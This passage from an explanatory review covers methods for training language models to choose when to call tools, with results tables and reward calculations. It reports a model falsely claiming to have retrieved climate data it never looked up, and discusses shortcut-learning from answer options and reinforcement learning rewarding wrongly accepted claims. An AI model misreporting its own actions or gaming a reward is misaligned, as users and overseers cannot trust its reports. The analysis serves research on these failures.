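| Moving objects | 26.8 | 59.3 | 56.1 | 64.2 |
| Heat and diffusion | 20.8 | 61.7 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| Climate | 39.2 | 77.5 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Epidemics | 18.9 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 57.6 | 61.2 | 62.4 |
| SciBench | 20.8 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Average | 30.2 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 66.1 |

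Lyu and colleagues' headline gain of 29.11 points is the difference between the trained and untrained models when neither has tools. A user who already has the tools would care more about the 8.5-point difference between forcing the untrained model to use them and letting the trained model choose. The gain was smallest on the two public tests, at 8 of 170 questions on MATH and 3 of 120 on SciBench.

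Training raised average tool-usage accuracy from 51.2 to 63.9 per cent, but the gain came entirely from easy questions. The model answered 59 per cent of these directly, up from 11 per cent, which removed many needless tool calls. On hard questions, it called a tool only 68 per cent of the time, down from 91 per cent, so it missed more of the calls it needed to make. That may be a poor trade for a chemist who worries more about wrong values than slow answers.

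Being able to call the tool also helped more on some subjects than on others. Access to it raised the trained model's correct answers from 90 to 94 of 120 on heat and diffusion, and from 46 to 67 of 90 on epidemics.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a model with 14 billion parameters on four of the sets. Its answers improved on all four, but its tool-usage accuracy averaged 58 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the smaller model on the same sets.

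Other models fail to call a tool when they should, or make calls that fail. To correct this, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Awareness to Adaptability*, train models first on examples generated by working backwards from uses of a tool, then on multi-step reasoning, and finally on material from particular scientific fields. They report that the trained models called tools more readily and that more of the calls ran successfully.

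### Simulators as both tool and answer key

Four of Lyu and colleagues' six question sets come from the same simulators that served as tools. The answer key for the Ewo question is the simulator's output, so the tool is right by definition. If the simulator were wrong about Ewo, a model that memorised the error would still be marked correct.

The test questions also closely resemble the training questions. Software generated both by inserting different numbers and places into templates, 5 for heat and diffusion and 4 for epidemics. High scores therefore show that the model can handle new values in a familiar type of question, but are weaker evidence that it can handle questions a scientist might phrase differently.

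Some questions may be answerable from the options alone. One question asks for the average temperature of Paris in 2093 and offers 8.50, 9.72, 10.93 and 12.15 °C. Neighbouring options differ by 1.215, a tenth of the correct answer, 12.15. A diffusion question offers 144.82, 159.30, 173.78 and 188.27, where the gap is 14.48 and the correct answer is 144.82. A model could learn to pick the option that is ten times the gap without learning any climate science or physics.

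The trained model got the Paris question wrong, so it had not learned to use this shortcut reliably. But the shortcut might help explain why it did better on climate questions without the simulator (81.7 per cent) than the untrained model did with it (77.5 per cent). A test with irregularly spaced options would show whether it does.

The same closeness weakens the comparison with larger models. Lyu and colleagues report that their model beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all four simulator sets, but those models answered without tools and had no training on the templates. On MATH, which was more familiar to the larger models, GPT-4o scored 82.9 per cent and the trained model scored 62.4.

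### Answers that describe lookups that never happened

The training solutions can also lead the model to claim that it retrieved data when it did not, which the accuracy scores do not capture. In one test without tools, the trained model had to describe the temperature trend in Ibb, a city in Yemen, from 2015 to 2100. Although it had retrieved nothing, it wrote "we then retrieve the temperatures for Ibb", gave 26.25 °C and 27.03 °C, and concluded that the temperature would rise by 2.7 per cent. The correct option was "Stable".

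The cause is probably step 2, which trains the model to reproduce solutions that describe real lookups. A reader cannot tell from such an answer whether a number came from the simulator or from memory. A false claim to have retrieved the number is a hallucination even when the number is right. Developers could probably reduce the problem by rewriting the solutions to state values without claiming to have looked them up, though Lyu and colleagues did not try this.

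A second risk is that Step 2 could increase hallucination, because it teaches the model thousands of unfamiliar values. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts made a model hallucinate more about things it had known before. Lyu and colleagues tested only their six sets of questions, so they would not have detected an increase in errors on other subjects.

### Training on pairs of attempts

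Fine-tuning on target answers trains a model to imitate examples. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and adjusts the model's weights to make the better response more probable relative to the other, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ross and colleagues used preference training in 2025 for When2Call, in which the model can answer, call a tool, ask the user for missing details, or say that none of its tools can help.

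Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, used DPO to reduce unnecessary calls. They first measured how well models could solve mathematics problems unaided, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The models did not consistently call Python less often on problems they nearly always solved without it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even where more than 90 per cent of its unaided attempts were correct.

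Each preference pair contrasts two attempts at the same problem, such as finding how many eggs there are in three boxes of 24. One attempt multiplies the numbers in text and answers 72. The other gets the same answer but runs Python twice, first to multiply the numbers and then to check the result. Training favours the first attempt.

The method cut tool calls by 82.8 per cent for ReTool-32B, which other researchers had trained to use Python, and raised its average accuracy by 3 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, tool calls fell by 22.7 per cent and average accuracy rose by 1 percentage point.

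Tool calls fell most on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, ReTool-32B went from 2.5 calls per problem to 0.5. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult competition for secondary-school students, it fell only from 3.1 to 2.5. This pattern makes sense, since Python should help most on hard problems. The smaller model's results were less consistent. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 43.3 to 33.3 per cent, though that competition has only 30 problems.

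Fewer calls may also improve accuracy by leaving less irrelevant text for the model to read. Zeng and colleagues report that access to Python lowered accuracy on problems that models usually solved without it, by an average of 3.3 to 14.5 points depending on the type of model. They selected those problems using the same direct attempts that served as the baseline, so luck probably exaggerates the harm, as it may have in Wu and colleagues' test of search. At least one measurement also looks faulty, because it has Claude Haiku 4.5 failing most of its direct attempts on 959 of 1,319 school problems. That is implausible for such a model, and software may have misread its answers.

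### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages calls

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for the correctness of its final answer, which Zeng and colleagues argue causes tool overuse. A call is worth making when (*q* − *p*) × *V* > *c*, and such a reward sets the cost *c* to zero. Any call that raises the chance of a right answer then meets this condition, even if the gain is a hundredth of a percentage point.

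Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and gets two right and two wrong. One of the right attempts used no tools and the other made four tool calls. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the average reward is 0 and both right attempts score 1 above it. Training therefore reinforces both equally, including the four tool calls.

When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per AIME problem. Tool calls rose faster in a 3-billion-parameter model.

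The lack of a penalty for tool calls cannot explain calls that make answers worse, because training on correctness should discourage those. Zeng and colleagues propose a second cause: models underestimate their own knowledge and trust tools too much. This fits the observed behaviour, but the evidence for it is the same behaviour it is meant to explain.

### A price for each call

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each tool call. OTC, published by Wang and colleagues in 2025, had already made the number of calls part of the reward. In Zeng and colleagues' version, a right answer earns 1 − 0.05 × (number of calls), and a wrong answer earns −1 regardless of the number of calls. In the example with four attempts, the right answer without calls earns 1 and the right answer with four calls earns 0.80, so training slightly favours the direct answer.

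The models were first trained on correctness alone, then with this balanced reward. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tool calls per problem in brackets.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, with a price per call | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, correctness only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
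| 32B, with a price per call | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Zeng and colleagues report that the average number of tool calls fell by 66.7 per cent for the 7B model and 60.7 per cent for the 32B model. (The rounded figures in the table give 58 per cent for the 32B model.) Average accuracy over the three tests fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by about 0.6 points for the 32B model. The drop in calls is good evidence that the reward influences how often a model calls a tool. However, Zeng and colleagues also increased the number of attempts per problem, so the reward may not account for the whole reduction.

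The price has to be small. Let *p* be the chance that a direct answer is right, *q* the chance after *k* calls, and *c* now the price per call. A direct answer has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1. An answer with tools has an expected reward of

*q* × (1 − *ck*) − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 − *qck*

The next table applies this to two of the ten questions in the earlier budget example, with the same invented chances. One call raises the chance of a right answer from 98 to 99 per cent for the question about gallium, and three calls raise it from 20 to 75 per cent for the one about the rare compound.

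| Expected reward | Direct answer | Tool, no price | Tool, 0.05 per call | Tool, 0.60 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point of gallium | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Melting point of a rare compound | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.85 |

With no penalty for calling the tool, the model does best to call it for both questions, even though it hardly helps with gallium. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the model does best to answer directly about gallium and look up the rare compound. With a penalty of 0.60, it does best to answer both directly. It is then wrong about the rare compound 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent when it uses the tool.

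A high penalty per tool call can give a right answer a lower reward than a wrong one. With a penalty of 0.60 per call, a right answer after four calls receives −1.4, while a wrong answer receives −1. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the penalty at 0.05 and allowing at most 16 calls, so a right answer always receives at least 0.20.

Even the small penalty for tool calls could be too large for research. If ten calls to a literature search raised the chance of a right answer from 60 to 80 per cent, the expected reward would be 0.20 with or without them. The model would have no incentive to search, although searching would halve its error rate.

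Giving "I don't know" a reward of 0 would limit the damage from a badly chosen penalty for tool use. With the high penalty, the model would do best to abstain on the rare compound, since guessing and using the tool both have negative expected rewards. With the low penalty, it would still do best to use the tool. This is the change to scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, applied to training.

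### Credit for each part of an attempt

A penalty for each tool call is the same whether the call found the answer or wasted time. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) instead estimates how much each part of an attempt contributed. Its method, CARL, divides an attempt into segments. In one segment, the model writes a tool call. In the next, it reads the result and notes what is relevant, and the software replaces the raw result with that note. In the last, the model gives its answer.

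A critic, a small network attached to the model, estimates the chance of a correct final answer before and after each segment. Each segment's credit is the change in this estimate. For the last segment, the actual outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) replaces the later estimate.

As an invented example, suppose a model must give the birth year of the chemist who discovered gallium:

| Segment | Estimate before | Estimate or outcome after | Credit |
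|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and finds a page giving 1838 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| Notes 1875, the year of the discovery, by mistake | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Answers 1875, which is wrong | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

The credits add up to −0.30, which is the outcome minus the first estimate. CARL reinforces the good search and discourages the bad note, whereas a method that gave one credit to the whole attempt would discourage both equally.

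Now suppose the model searches for the chemical symbol for gold, which it already knows. The estimate might be 0.95 both before and after the search, so the search gets no credit even though the final answer is right. Zero credit keeps training from reinforcing a needless search, but doesn't by itself discourage one. A search that brings in misleading text lowers the estimate and gets negative credit.

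The critic must be reasonably accurate before this works, so Kumar and colleagues first train it on attempts by the untrained model, some with forced tool calls and some without tools. At the end of training, the critic's estimates, made before the model wrote its first word, separated questions the 7-billion-parameter model could answer from memory from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.93. Unlike a probe that steers tool calls, the critic is not used after training, because the model itself has learned to choose.

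### Results with CARL

Kumar and colleagues compared CARL with Search-R1, a method that trains models to search by rewarding correct final answers. They used three sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. With the 7B model, average accuracy was 42.2 per cent for CARL and 35.5 per cent for the better version of Search-R1. With a 3B model, the figures were 35.4 and 25.8 per cent, respectively.

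CARL also made the model more selective. On questions within its memory, the 7B model searched 38.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.6 per cent after Search-R1 training, yet its accuracy was higher, at 87.0 rather than 77.2 per cent. On questions beyond its memory, it searched 97.8 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 95.4 per cent for Search-R1, so CARL did not add missed calls as Lyu and colleagues' method did.

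A question counted as within the model's memory if one of five direct attempts was right. This standard is lenient, because a model that is right one time in five could still benefit from a tool, so some of the calls counted as unnecessary may have been useful.

The two methods differ in more than how they assign credit. For example, CARL's model writes its calls as Python code and replaces search results with short notes. Another experiment with the 3B model comes closer to isolating the effect of credit assignment. Kumar and colleagues found that average accuracy over five sets of questions was 48.0 per cent when each segment got only its own credit, compared with 40.9 per cent when they kept the segments but credited each one with everything that followed it.

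Teaching the model to search did not noticeably reduce its knowledge. Its scores without tools on tests such as MMLU and TruthfulQA stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's. But poor search results could still make its answers worse. When the researchers forced it to search on questions it could already answer, it got 85.5 per cent right with normal results and 79.5 per cent with unrelated passages.

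### Confident wrong answers

Kumar and colleagues also chose 200 questions that the untrained model had answered wrongly in all five direct attempts, then counted how often models gave confident wrong answers.

| Model and training | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 62% | 68% |
| Untrained, optional tools | 41% | 50% |
| Search-R1 | 24% | 32% |
| CARL | 9% | 14% |

Access to tools lowered the rate for the 7B model by 21 points, ordinary search training lowered it by another 17, and CARL lowered it by another 15. These are large reductions on the questions where a model without tools is most likely to guess.

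Kumar and colleagues' main results cover 1,500 questions from the same three sets. CARL got about 633 right, including about 322 of the 370 within the model's memory. That leaves about 311 right answers to the 1,130 questions beyond its memory, or 28 per cent, so the 9 per cent does not mean that the model got the other 91 per cent right. The same calculation for Search-R1 gives 22 per cent.

If the 200 questions are typical, nearly two-thirds of CARL's replies to them were neither right nor confidently wrong. These replies may have been abstentions, hedged answers or attempts that ended without an answer. Kumar and colleagues do not explain how they judged confidence. A rise in abstention would be useful but surprising, because they did not reward it in training. The fall from 24 to 9 per cent therefore suggests that the model misleads users less often, but it is weaker evidence that the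 model knows or finds much more.

Most of the remaining errors would persist even if the model made better decisions about when to search. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three sets, 48 per cent of CARL's errors came from irrelevant search results and 14 per cent from badly worded queries. Replacing the simple word-matching search engine with a commercial one raised accuracy from 30.4 to 45.0 per cent, a gain larger than the 8.3-point gap between CARL and Search-R1.

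### Larger models, new tools and changing limits

The largest model in these training experiments had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest open models have. The benefit of training may shrink as models grow. CARL's advantage over the best version of Search-R1 was 9.6 points with the 3B model and 6.7 points with the 7B model, and in Wu and colleagues' tests search added little to GPT-5.5's average scores. But leading models now work for hours and may make hundreds of tool calls, so each flaw in how they choose calls does more harm. The published experiments do not cover such long tasks.

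These training methods also rely on answers that a program can check. Lyu and colleagues come closest to open research. Their model had to design, for example, a shipping route from Singapore to Dubai that adds as little as possible to global warming, but a simulator still scored every route. After preference training on proposals ranked by the simulator, the share of climate proposals that met the requirements rose from 31.8 to 49.2 per cent, while tool calls per question fell from 7.21 to 2.70.

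No simulator can score an answer about what the literature implies for a disputed treatment. A developer could use an automatic checker like the one Fan and colleagues built, which compares claims with cited papers. But reinforcement learning would then also reward claims the checker wrongly accepted, and the model might learn to produce more of them.

It is also unclear how well the choice transfers to new tools. Lyu and colleagues note that their method needs separate training for each scientific field. Kumar and colleagues tested CARL on questions about financial tables that were not in its training data, and it did better than the untrained model with tools, but the tools were still search and Python. The commercial search engine was not entirely new either, since it had supplied 30 per cent of the searches used to prepare the critic. Qi and colleagues found that merely renaming a tool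 made errors much more common, so a model trained to call one chemical database may behave differently with another.

Which questions are easy or hard for a model also changes as it learns. Lyu and colleagues re-sort the questions during training, and CARL's critic keeps learning alongside the model. Once training ends, the model's tool-calling habits are fixed until the next round of such training. If a developer later fine-tunes the model on chemistry, it may learn some compounds' melting points and forget others, but still call tools based on what it knew before.

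Facts change, so a question that a model could once answer correctly may later require a search. For example, a model that learned in 2024 to answer the question about Saturn's moons directly would need to search by 2026. A developer can sort the training questions again with a current answer key, but for facts that are likely to change, instructing the model to search every time is simpler and safer.
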